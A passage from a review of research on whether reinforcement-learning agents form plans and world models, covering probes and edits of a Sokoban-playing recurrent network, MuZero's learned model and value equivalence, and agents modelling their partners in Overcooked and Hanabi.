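| Agent's next arrival | 1 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next arrival | 3 × 3 | 0.90 | 0.46 |

The comparison with the raw board is a fairly weak test, because the memory at each square combines information from across the board even before training. An untrained DRC would have been a better control. Still, a linear probe is unlikely to predict a box's route from an untrained network's memory, because the route depends on how the agent solves the level. The probe scores also rose considerably during training.

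The agent seems to store its plan as directions tied to squares, each indicating which way to push a box that reaches that square, rather than as a timetable of moves. Probes that read an entire layer were only slightly better than probes of the raw board at predicting the agent's action 1 to 10 steps ahead. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and found that such directions predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

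### How a plan takes shape

Bush and colleagues decoded the plan after every tick to watch it develop. Arrows spread forward from boxes and backward from targets, often for several boxes at once, until the two ends met. In one level, the plan first sent a box down a corridor by the shortest route, which would have cut the agent off from another box and target. The plan switched to a longer route over the next few ticks. In another level, the plan briefly sent two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of them. These examples are hand-picked, but the plans also improved on average. In 1,000 episodes where the agent had to stand still for five steps, its decoded plan became a steadily better prediction of what it would do.

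A further test used levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor with another box at the far end. As the corridor got longer, the agent needed more time standing still before it could solve at least half of the 80 levels:

| Corridor length | Extra steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

The delay seems to depend on the length of the path around the walls, rather than on the time information takes to cross the board. The network makes nine updates per step, so information can travel nine squares in that time, straight through walls. The board is only eight squares wide, so a corridor of length 14 has to bend to fit. One would expect this delay if the network extends its plan along the corridor a few squares at a time.

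To check that the agent uses its plan, Bush and colleagues edited the plan in the agent's memory. They designed 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route in both. They added the probe's "never" direction to the memory at the squares on the short route, and an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

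Editing the last layer worked in 98.8% of the levels testing the agent's path and 80.6% of those testing a box's route. Editing either of the other two layers worked in 90% to 95% of the agent-path levels and 56% to 73% of the box-route levels. Random edits of similar size worked in about 30% of cases, except for box routes in the last layer, where they worked in 4%. Some of the success may come simply from closing off the short route, since leaving out the "never" marks made the edits less effective, especially for the agent's path.

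Another experiment avoids this problem. In 200 levels similar to those with the blocked corridor, the agent failed every time unless it had extra steps to think. Adding an arrow that represented the agent entering the corridor, or the box moving out of the way, often made it succeed without the extra steps. Which arrow worked depended on the layer. The edit thus supplied part of the plan that the agent otherwise needed extra steps to work out.

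The plans and the benefit from extra time also appear together during training. Bush and colleagues tested 50 versions of the agent, saved every million steps. Only versions with well-formed plans reliably solved more levels when they had to wait. A correlation across training is weak evidence on its own, but this one fits the results of the edits.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that their DRC agent often walks in circles before making an irreversible push, which gives it more time to plan. Its decoded plan changed 60% faster during these loops than at other times.

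### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later examined the same network's 96 channels individually, without probes, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). They identified 59 as "path channels". In a channel for pushing right, for example, a high value at a square means that a box there will go right. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others, the long-term channels, cover later ones. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over.

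The network's kernels turn these values into routes. A simplified formula for a single row of the board shows the idea. Let *r*(*x*) be the strength of "push right" at square *x*. After one update it becomes

*r′*(*x*) = *r*(*x*) + *a*[*r*(*x* − 1) + *r*(*x* + 1)] − *b* *w*(*x*) − *c* *d*(*x*)

Here *w*(*x*) is 1 if there is an obstacle at *x* and 0 otherwise, *d*(*x*) is the strength of "push down" at the same square, and *a*, *b* and *c* are positive weights. (The real network has several channels for each direction and keeps the values within limits.)

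Kernels that read the board first place high values next to boxes and targets. The term *r*(*x* − 1) then extends a route forward from a box, and *r*(*x* + 1) extends one backward from a target. Weaker kernels pass activity from one direction's channels to another's, so routes can turn but tend to go straight. At an obstacle, the value becomes negative. The same kernels that extend a route then spread this negative value back along it, which erases the dead end and lets an alternative grow. The last term makes the directions compete, so if a box could go either right or down, the stronger option suppresses the weaker one.

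Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by changing parts of the network:

| Change to the network | Effect |
|---|---|
| Erase long-term information from all 59 path channels | Solves 57.6% fewer levels |
| Erase it from 37 path channels picked at random | Solves 41.3% fewer |
| Erase it from the 37 other channels | Solves 10.5% fewer |
| Edit the box and agent channels to cause a different move | Works in 88.1% of cases |
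| Make negative values positive in long-term channels | Prevents the erasing of a route in 85.1% of cases |
| Make negative values positive in short-term channels | Prevents it in 48.9% of cases |

In a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections between the "right" and "down" channels left both routes active, as the account predicts. The researchers also found path channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. But they couldn't interpret 21 of the channels, and they can't explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes its plan unnecessarily.

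Whether this process counts as search depends on how much evaluation search must involve. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They tentatively concluded that the DRC doesn't do this, because they couldn't find a value for each plan. The later work shows that the network does represent competing routes at the same time, but doesn't compare their lengths. When the researchers loaded its memory with two unfinished routes, each two squares short of the target, the network chose the 13-square route over the 7-square one. It normally prefers short routes only because they connect sooner. The network therefore evaluates whether a route is possible, but not how much reward it would bring.

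### Other networks and other games

The DRC is unusually well suited to Sokoban. Its memory has the same shape as the board, and its kernels apply the same local rule everywhere, as the game does. This structure makes rules like Sokoban's easy to learn, even though the designers didn't build in a model of the game.

Some features of this design aren't necessary for planning. Bush and colleagues found similar plans in a nine-layer DRC that runs only once per move, and in a network with 24 blocks of layers and no memory. In the second network, box routes were easiest to decode around the 10th block and the agent's own path around the 16th, which suggests that the network computes the boxes' routes before the agent's path. Both networks still use a grid and local kernels, so these results don't show what an agent without them would learn.

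The results for a DRC trained on a small version of Pac-Man are less clear. Probes for the agent's path over the rest of the episode found little. Ghosts chase the player, so a route worked out far in advance may be of little use. Probes for the path over the next 16 steps did better, but Bush and colleagues weren't sure whether the network represents the directions of its moves or only the squares it will visit. They didn't report any edits in this game.

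Evidence from other architectures mostly concerns networks that didn't learn from reward alone. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) probed a language model navigating a grid. The best probe predicted the next move with 66% accuracy, but predicted all of the next five moves correctly only 7% of the time. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, but that baseline is easy to beat because a route often continues in the same direction.

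Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose network learned from search results as AlphaZero's did, represents its own future moves, but it doesn't always play the move it has planned. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move appeared in the network's middle layers but the final output was a different move. The network still represented future moves normally in these puzzles, but later layers overrode the right move in favour of safer play. Steering the network away from this preference recovered 71.7% of the solutions.

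The closest thing to a replication in 2026 came from a team of AI agents. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave the team a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it plans, without providing the original results. Du and Chung had divided the Bush paper into 11 findings, and the team's reports contained 8.33 of them on average. The team did best on the probing results, did worse on the edits, and missed the finding that plans spread from both ends. The original paper may have been in the models' training data, though other systems built on the same models recovered only 6% to 19% of the findings. The reports add some support for the original results but don't extend them to a new game.

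### Does the plan contain a model of the game?

The extension kernels encode a rule of Sokoban, that a box pushed right moves one square to the right. Together with signals from walls, the kernels let the network reject impossible pushes. Taufeeque and colleagues report finding "some components of a transition model", and Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent has an implicit world model.

Any model of Sokoban, including a simulator written by hand, would have to consist of rules for that one game, as the rules built into these weights do. How much the network can predict with them matters more. A simulator takes any board and any move and returns the next board, while the kernels take one piece of a route and produce the next piece. Neither group has shown that the network can represent the whole board as it would look after a series of pushes.

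The DRC therefore falls well short of the stricter definitions. Richens and colleagues require the whole transition function. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) requires that a model's predicted internal state match the one it would reach after actually taking the action, and that no information about the environment be lost. Even successful agents with purpose-built models failed this standard. There is also no theoretical reason to expect a complete model in the DRC. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) proves that agents encode an accurate transition model if they learn values for a rich enough set of rewards, but the DRC learned from only one.

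The DRC has a model in the fifth sense, predicting the effects of actions not taken, but only in a limited form. When it abandons a route, its memory has represented a series of pushes that it never makes and the obstacle that rules them out. This is more than anyone has shown for the blind navigator. The DRC may also anticipate some bad pushes. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited their agent's plan to send a box in a particular direction, the edit worked only 49% of the time, and the agent tended to resist pushes that would leave the box stuck. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they counted an edit as successful if the box could be sent in any of the three other directions without getting stuck. But they acknowledge that the agent may have resisted because the rest of its memory still contained the old plan.

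The network's knowledge extends partly to altered levels. Bush and colleagues found that the agent still formed plans in levels with five or six boxes, and even in levels where the agent was missing from the board. In their examples, it found a new route when a wall appeared across the old one. When a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, it switched in only three of five cases, perhaps because it treats a completed route as final. On much larger boards, the plans faded after 10 to 15 squares, but Taufeeque and colleagues extended them by strengthening the kernels that maintain the network's memory.

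All these tests change the layout of a level but keep the rules for moving and pushing. The agent's kernels apply everywhere, so it should do well on new layouts, and its success shows that it hasn't just memorised solutions. A more revealing test would change the rules, for example by making each pushed box slide two squares. An agent with a separate model could learn the new rule and keep using the same planning procedure. In the DRC, the kernels that encode how boxes move also build and erase routes, so learning the new rule would mean changing the planning procedure too.

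## How much of its environment does MuZero's model capture?

Unlike the DRC, MuZero, a program from Google DeepMind, has a separate network for predicting what follows from an action. But its designers let that network leave out anything that doesn't help it predict rewards, values and good moves. MuZero plays Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) at a superhuman level, so studying its model can help show how incomplete a model can be while still supporting strong play.

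### Three functions and a search

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, kept AlphaZero's method of searching through future moves but replaced the rules of the game with learned functions:

- The representation function *h* encodes recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of an Atari game, as an array of numbers called the latent state, *s*₀.
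- The dynamics function *g* takes a latent state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state: (*r*ₖ, *s*ₖ) = *g*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *a*ₖ).
- The prediction function *f* takes a latent state and returns a probability for each possible next action and an estimate of the value: (*p*ₖ, *v*ₖ) = *f*(*s*ₖ). The probabilities are known as the policy prior.

To train these functions, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes its first moment, and applies *g* repeatedly to the five actions the agent went on to take. The loss adds up the errors along the way:

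loss = Σₖ [error in *r*ₖ + error in *v*ₖ + error in *p*ₖ], for *k* = 0 to 5

The correct reward is the one the agent received. The correct value is the result of the game or, in Atari, the next few rewards plus an estimate of what follows. The target for *p*ₖ is how often the search tried each action at that point. (The full loss also discourages large weights, and there is no reward to predict at *k* = 0.)

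No term in MuZero's loss compares a latent state with a board or a picture, so nothing trains MuZero to predict observations. The loss also doesn't require the latent state that *g* predicts to match the one that *h* will produce a step later, so MuZero's latent state isn't trained to predict its own next value, which an approximate information state must do.

Before each move, MuZero encodes the present situation and runs a series of simulations, 800 in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation follows a path of imagined actions, at each point taking the action *a* with the highest score:

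*Q*(*a*) + *c* *P*(*a*) √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*))

Here *Q*(*a*) is the average value found so far on paths through action *a*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *P*(*a*) is the action's probability under the policy prior. *N*(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried *a*, *N* is the total for all actions at that point, and *c* is about 1.25. When the path reaches an untried action, *g* computes a new latent state and *f* computes its value, which updates the averages back along the path. MuZero has a list of legal moves only for the real position, so deeper in the search it may try illegal moves or continue after the game has ended.

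MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength in Go and beat the best earlier model-free agent in 42 of 57 Atari games. In Go, searching up to a hundred times longer than in training improved MuZero's play as much as it improved AlphaZero's, even though AlphaZero searches with the exact rules. Longer searches helped much less in Atari, and the gains stopped at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that MuZero's model is less accurate in Atari than in Go.

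### Models that get only the values right

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise account of what such a model may leave out. Take a policy *π* and any function *v* that assigns a number to each state. The Bellman operator 𝒯 combines them into a new function:

(𝒯_π *v*)(*s*) = *E*[*r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* *v*(*s′*)]

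For a policy *π* and a function *v* of states, the Bellman operator gives the expected immediate reward under *π* plus the discounted expected *v* of the next state. A model has its own version of the operator, which uses the model's rewards and transitions. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions *V*, if both operators give the same result for every *π* in Π and every *v* in *V*.

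Each pairing of a policy with a function gives one equation per state. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, that is 20 equations for a transition function with 2,000 entries. Pairing five sufficiently different policies with 20 independent functions determines all the entries, so the only value-equivalent model is the true one.

In a follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues drop the arbitrary functions. A model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies Π if it gives the correct value function for every policy in Π. This allows many more models, because most functions of the state aren't the value of any policy.

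For example, suppose a robot carries a parcel from a dock into a room. On each visit the room's lamp is red with probability 0.3 and blue with probability 0.7. In the room the robot can deliver the parcel, which earns 10 and ends the task, or return to the dock for nothing. The discount factor is 0.9. The red room and the blue room look different, but they offer the same rewards and the same futures. Now take a model in which the lamp is always red. If the robot always delivers, the true value of being at the dock is

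0.9 × (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 10) = 9

and the model's value is 0.9 × 10, which is also 9. The model is wrong about the lamp 70% of the time and loses nothing by it. MuZero could go further and use one latent state for both rooms.

Merging the two colours is harmless only for policies that treat them alike. If a robot delivers under a red lamp but returns to the dock under a blue one, the true value *V* of the dock satisfies *V* = 0.9 × (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.9*V*), which gives about 6.24, while the model still gives 9. Adding this policy to Π rules the model out, even though planning with the model would still produce the best policy.

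Grimm and colleagues prove that a model with correct values for every deterministic policy always leads to an optimal plan. Even such a model can be badly wrong about what happens. In a grid of four rooms, they found such a model with many diagonal moves that the real environment doesn't allow. Its errors balanced out, so every policy had the right value.

MuZero is trained to capture much less than its whole environment. Grimm and colleagues show, under some simplifying assumptions, that reducing its loss limits the value error for a single policy, the agent's current one. When they also trained the model on the values of the agent's past policies, scores across the Atari games rose slightly.

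Randomness causes another problem. Suppose a move leads to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0 with equal probability, and a model reproduces these probabilities exactly. A state drawn from the model matches the real outcome only half the time. Training values on such mismatched pairs pulls both estimates toward 5. *λ-models* (2023) proves that MuZero's way of learning values can miss the correct solution for this reason, and *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves a similar result even for the true transition model. The original MuZero's dynamics function isn't random, so it avoids this error, but its search can't branch into the two outcomes.

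### How far the model can be trusted

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how close trained agents come to value equivalence. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence earned.

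For the agent's own policy, the model's predictions were almost perfect one or a few steps ahead, but the errors grew steadily with the number of steps and were already noticeable within the 5 or 10 steps used in training. The model is therefore not value equivalent even for the policy that produced its training data.

Next, He and colleagues ranked every possible sequence of a fixed length, such as all 256 sequences of eight moves in Cart Pole, by how likely the agent was to choose it. The error was larger for less likely sequences. This pattern held in all three environments and seemed to strengthen with training, perhaps because the agents' behaviour became more predictable.

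An agent whose model is accurate only for familiar behaviour may fail to recognise better behaviour. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training made large errors on the policies the same agents adopted later. This was less evident in Breakout, possibly because the test covered only five steps.

To test how this affects planning, He and colleagues gave every action the same prior probability. They also replaced the value estimates at the ends of the search paths with random play inside the model, so that the results would depend on the model rather than the value network. This unguided search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much worse than the same search with a perfect simulator. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

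The failure in Lunar Lander is better evidence against the learned model than the failure in Breakout, because removing the prior in Lunar Lander hurt performance more with the learned model than with the perfect simulator. This was not the case in Breakout, so unguided search may be a poor way to play that game with any model.

The policy prior prevents much of this damage through its role in the search formula. Suppose the search has run 49 simulations from some position without trying a certain action. If the action's prior probability is 0.01, the second term of its score is 1.25 × 0.01 × 7, or about 0.09, and an action with a decent average value will easily score higher. If four actions have equal priors, the same term is about 2.2, which is more than any average value can reach, so the search would have tried the action long before. The prior is trained to imitate the agent's earlier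 searches, which chose the actions that fill the training data, so it steers the search toward actions whose results the model has been trained most to predict. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues found that the paths the search explored had smaller value errors with the prior than without it.

With the prior restored, planning with the learned model did better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. He and colleagues suspect that the model mainly helps by giving the agent a more powerful way to represent values and policies, much as extra computation does in the DRC. However, their agents played three fairly simple games, and later versions of MuZero add training signals that might produce a better model.

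### Playing without the search

If good play depended on the model, switching off the search at test time should make MuZero play much worse. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) compared versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Go on a small board, Sokoban, Atari games and simulated robots. The table gives median scores, scaled so that an untrained network scores 0% and the full program scores 100%.

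| Where MuZero uses its full search | Score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looks one step ahead during training) | 46.7% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Only to compute what the policy should learn | 68.5% |
| For both of these | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose actions in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search comes during training. By the end, the policy network has learned most of what search can provide, and it can act without using the model. Search at test time made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum.

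A better model wouldn't have helped much. When Hamrick and colleagues let trained agents search with a perfect simulator instead of the learned model, scores rose by a median of only about 2 percentage points. (The score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but the simulator also gave the agent hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.) But a search that tried actions in a fixed order, ignoring the prior, performed terribly even with the simulator. The simulator's transitions were perfect, so the errors must have come from the value network, which is also unreliable in positions the agent rarely reaches. Those errors can't explain the results of He and colleagues, who removed the value network from their own test, but they do mean that other parts of MuZero depend on familiar situations as much as its model does.

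The same study tested a common argument for having a model, that planning helps in unfamiliar surroundings. Agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a small version of Pac-Man gained only slightly from searching in new mazes, and very long searches with the learned model made them perform worse.

### Looking at the latent states

A decoder that reconstructs observations from MuZero's latent states can show what those states contain, which value errors can't. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added one to MuZero in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* and used it on Go, the five-in-a-row game Gomoku, and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong.

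In the board games, the decoded stones were accurate for the current position and the first few imagined moves, but many had blurred after 20 moves. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball, the paddle and the ghosts blurred or disappeared much sooner. Positions from early in training, when the agent played very differently, were also decoded less accurately.

Unlike the probes discussed so far, the decoder trained together with MuZero, and its errors helped shape the latent states. For the Atari games, Guei and colleagues also rewarded agreement between predicted and encoded states. These changes had little overall effect on playing strength, but because of them the pictures probably overstate how much an ordinary MuZero retains about the screen. The pictures can also leave out information that the latent states contain. In Breakout, the decoder failed to draw the ball even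 for the current frame, yet the agent scored about 359 points a game, which it could hardly have done without information about the ball. The decoder probably missed the ball because a few wrong pixels add very little to its loss.

In Gomoku, Guei and colleagues found that MuZero's search included illegal positions. Some had a stone on an occupied point, and in others White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The decoded boards for these positions were blurry, and the model did not represent that the game was over, but it still predicted the winner accurately for about ten moves past the end.

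Guei and colleagues argue that planning makes up for many of these errors because the search averages values over many imagined positions. For example, if four estimates are off by +0.3, −0.2, +0.1 and −0.1, their average is off by only 0.025. In Go, averages over 15 or 30 successive predictions were much more accurate than single predictions. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the errors tended to be in the same direction, but they stayed within limits. Planning may still work with such errors, since overestimating every action by the same amount doesn't change which one looks best.

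This correction is limited because the latent states stay wrong and averaging can't remove a bias that favours one action. Longer searches kept improving play in Go and Gomoku, but performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the number of simulations reached the thousands.

*Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) found that MuZero's imagined states can drift away from its encoded ones. The study used latent states of only four or eight numbers and the task MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The researchers encoded each observation from a successful run with *h*, then encoded only the first observation and let *g* predict the later latent states from the same actions. The two sequences of states ended up in different regions of the latent space.

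This mismatch doesn't necessarily make the predictions wrong, because *f* can learn to give correct values in both regions. The MountainCar models were quite good, with encoded states that largely preserved the car's position and velocity even though MuZero had learned from reward alone. Agents that saw the real state only once every ten steps still solved the task by relying on *g* in between. After extra training to bring the states from the two paths closer together, one agent managed with only one observation every 200 steps. However, de Vries and colleagues ran this test only once per version.

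### When reward is enough to recover the state

MountainCar has only two hidden quantities for a model to learn, and the value depends on both. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for a standard control problem, in which the system is linear, the observations are noisy, and the cost is a quadratic function of the state and the control input. A learner that only predicts future costs, as MuZero predicts rewards, can recover the best available estimate of the hidden state and a nearly optimal controller, provided that the costs eventually depend on every part of the state.

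The learner recovers the state only up to a rotation. If the cost is *x*² + *y*², the points (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have a cost of 25, so costs alone can't determine which way the axes point. Tian and colleagues warn that a model trained to predict one step at a time may therefore use inconsistent coordinates before and after the step. They recommend predicting several steps or aligning the coordinates explicitly. Inconsistent coordinates could be one source of the mismatch that de Vries and colleagues saw.

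*What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) reports a much less favourable result. The study used a network modelled on DreamerV3, an agent that learns to reconstruct its observations as well as to predict reward. The images contained the four quantities that the task depended on, along with a more conspicuous distraction. A linear probe recovered the four quantities from the network's latent state with an average *R*² of only 0.10 when the network also had to predict a single number combining them, and 0.765 when it had to predict all four. When the network had one, two, three or four independent targets, the probe could recover exactly that many of the quantities.

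The two results are consistent because the targets differ. To predict *x* + *y*, a network needs to keep only the sum. Tian and colleagues' encoder is linear, so it can predict *x*² + *y*² only by keeping both coordinates. A neural network like MuZero's could store *x*² + *y*² as a single number, but it then couldn't predict the cost after a push that adds 1 to *x*, because (*x* + 1)² + *y*² depends on *x* as well as on the stored number. Predicting the results of different actions can therefore require a model to retain more of the state.

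This applies only to actions that appear in the training data. Tian and colleagues collect their data with random control inputs, which exercise the whole system. But MuZero learns from its own play, which becomes more predictable as it improves.

### A model of the agent's own play

MuZero has a model in the fifth sense, because it predicts the results of actions it hasn't taken and uses those predictions before it moves. But the predictions are reliable mainly for actions the agent is likely to choose, whereas the partial models that researchers have derived from affordances cover the actions that can achieve something.

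The agents that He and colleagues studied learned to play well with models that were wrong about most unfamiliar actions and not value equivalent in general. This is evidence against the strongest reading of the claim about controllers, that good control requires an accurate model of what every action would do. It isn't a counterexample to Richens and colleagues' theorem, since each MuZero agent pursued one reward in one game. The results are consistent with the weaker claim that capable agents keep track of the facts that matter to their task, because the latent states encode the stones on the board and the car's position and velocity.

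MuZero can't show that even a local model is necessary, because its designers gave it a network for one and trained that network directly. Its model seems to matter most in Go, where the evidence for the model's accuracy is also best. But the long searches that did about as well as AlphaZero's used the policy prior, so they mostly tested the model on sensible moves. Running He and colleagues' unguided search in Go, with AlphaZero's exact rules as the comparison, would show whether the model is also accurate for moves that no strong player would consider.

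## Do agents trained alongside others represent them?

Unlike a maze or a Sokoban level, many environments contain other agents whose behaviour affects the reward. For each agent, the others are part of the environment, so facts about them are part of the environment state. If capable agents keep track of the hidden facts that matter to their task, they should also keep track of facts about other agents when doing so helps them earn more reward.

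Suppose a second delivery robot shares the corridor. The first robot might gain from knowing how fast its partner is, which cell it is heading for, or where it believes the parcel to be. The partner's skill and target are ordinary hidden facts, like the layout of a house, but its belief can be false. If someone moves the parcel from cell 4 to cell 2 while the partner's sensor is off, the partner will still go to cell 4. The first robot can predict this only if it represents the parcel's real position separately from where its partner believes it is. Researchers have found some evidence that agents trained on reward represent their partners' skills and targets, but not that they represent their partners' beliefs.

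### Three agents and three landmarks

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, ran an early test. Three agents move around a flat area with three landmarks, and have 25 steps to spread out so that each landmark has an agent nearby. The reward rises as the nearest agent to each landmark gets closer, and falls with every collision. Each agent observes its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents. Its network has no memory, and passes these 14 numbers through two hidden layers to output an acceleration.

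Matiisen and colleagues recorded 4,000 episodes and trained a linear decoder to predict which landmark each of the other agents would end up covering. The decoder was right 50% to 70% of the time using an agent's first hidden layer, compared with 33% for guessing. It was less accurate with the raw observation or the second hidden layer, and no better than chance with the agent's own actions. The decoder beat chance even at the first step.

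With the standard training method, the decoder had scored even higher because the agents tended to go to particular landmarks. In one run, agent 3 ended up at landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes in which the team covered all three, so a decoder could predict its target almost perfectly by always guessing landmark 3. Matiisen and colleagues therefore shuffled the order of the agents before every training episode. Each agent's observation lists the others in a certain order, and without shuffling a network can learn, for example, that the last agent in the list always goes to landmark 3. Shuffling makes such a rule useless, and the scores of 50% to 70% come from agents trained this way.

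Even for these agents, the 33% chance baseline is too low. When the team succeeds, the three agents finish at different landmarks, so a decoder that detected only an agent's own target could rule out that landmark and predict each of the other agents' targets with 50% accuracy. The study also has no untrained-network control. Which landmark another agent is closest to depends on distances, which are not linear functions of the coordinates, but a hidden layer of 128 random units might already make those distances easier for a linear decoder to read. The higher scores suggest that the agents represent each other's targets, but the evidence is weaker than the comparison with chance implies.

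### Fixed habits instead of models

The agents' preferences for particular landmarks confounded the decoding test, but they are also informative. Matiisen and colleagues took agents trained by the standard method and replaced two of the three with scripted agents, each of which always went straight to its own fixed landmark. The remaining agent only had to go to the free landmark. The table shows how often this new team covered all three landmarks. The figures in brackets show how often the remaining agent had covered the free landmark when the original team succeeded.

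| | Landmark 1 free | Landmark 2 free | Landmark 3 free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 65% (74%) | 42% (25%) | 3% (1%) |
| Agent 2 | 28% (25%) | 75% (75%) | 2% (0%) |
| Agent 3 | 5% (1%) | 2% (0%) | 78% (99%) |

The original team succeeded in 48% of episodes. With scripted partners, each agent did better when its favourite landmark was free, and agent 3 almost always failed when it wasn't. An agent that worked out where its partners were going would have done about equally well in all three cases.

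When partners have fixed habits, training can build their targets into the agent's weights, just as it can the position of a wall that never moves, so the agent doesn't have to infer them in each episode. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) calls this kind of encoding implicit modelling. For example, a policy that is optimal against one opponent encodes that opponent's behaviour without predicting anything. An observer could work out the partners' habits from the agent's policy, but a probe might find nothing about them in the agent's activations.

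Agents trained with shuffling did about as well with scripted partners as with each other. Two other changes were less successful. When all three agents shared a single network, they did better with the scripted partners but worse with each other. Training several alternative networks for each position improved teamwork among the trained agents but didn't fix their problems working with new partners.

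Agents show the same weakness in the card game Hanabi, which is a harder setting. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed the game as a test for AI partly because people seem to learn it using theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know and intend. Yet according to *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022), a learning agent called Rainbow averages about 18.2 points out of 25 when it plays with copies of itself and close to zero with unfamiliar partners. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) concludes that Hanabi has many excellent but incompatible styles of play.

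These scores show that a Hanabi agent can cooperate well without a model of its partner that would work for other partners. The agent may still represent something about the partners it trained with. It may draw correct conclusions from their hints and store them, but only because they use the same private code. With a partner who uses another code, the same inference gives wrong answers.

### A partner's speed in the kitchen

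An agent can't rely on a partner's habits if its partner keeps changing. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained agents under this condition in Overcooked-AI, a simple video game. Two cooks share a kitchen of at most 5 × 5 squares and earn a joint reward for each soup they deliver. The agent has a recurrent memory of 128 numbers, and nothing in its design or reward is meant to make it model its partner. (For the first third of training, it also earned small rewards for steps such as putting onions in the pot.)

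The task has two subtasks, preparing ingredients and serving soup. The partner has a fixed network for each, and its skill at a subtask depends on how many steps it must wait between actions. In training, the wait was 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps, drawn separately for each subtask, so a partner could be fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving. The tests used waits of 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 steps. The agent can't observe these waits directly, but it has an extra action that sets which subtask its partner works on, so it benefits from learning what each partner is good at.

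Agents trained this way delivered more soup than agents without a memory and agents that had trained with only one partner. They also more consistently gave each partner the subtask it was faster at. In a separate experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one with the opposite strengths. Soup production fell and then recovered as the agent moved its partner from mostly preparing ingredients to mostly serving.

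Linear probes were then trained to predict the partner's speed at each subtask from the agent's memory, averaged over the episode up to a given moment. At the start of the episode, they did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but they improved as the agent saw more of its partner. They were most accurate for agents that had trained with varied partners and could assign the subtasks. Accuracy was much lower for agents that had trained with varied partners but couldn't assign subtasks, lower even than for agents that had trained with only one partner.

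The "only when it matters" in the paper's title is too strong, because the probes improved over the episode in all three groups. Agents trained with a single partner had no reason to learn to distinguish partners' speeds, yet their memories contained some information about speed. This may be because a kitchen with a fast partner changes faster, and any memory of recent events will reflect that. An untrained network might show the same effect, but Mon-Williams and colleagues compared the probes only with random numbers. They also trained and tested the probes on different episodes with the same 46 partners, so a probe could have succeeded partly by recognising individual partners.

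The differences between the groups are better evidence than the accuracies themselves, but they could have another explanation. If an agent assigns each partner to the subtask that partner does best, its choices reveal which subtask that is. The agent's memory probably reflects those choices, so the probe may partly be decoding them rather than an estimate of the partner's speed. Agents that can't assign subtasks make no such choices, which could account for some of the difference. Running the same recorded episodes through every network, as Dwivedi and colleagues did with their navigators, would be a fairer comparison. Editing the stored speed could also show whether the agent uses it to assign work.

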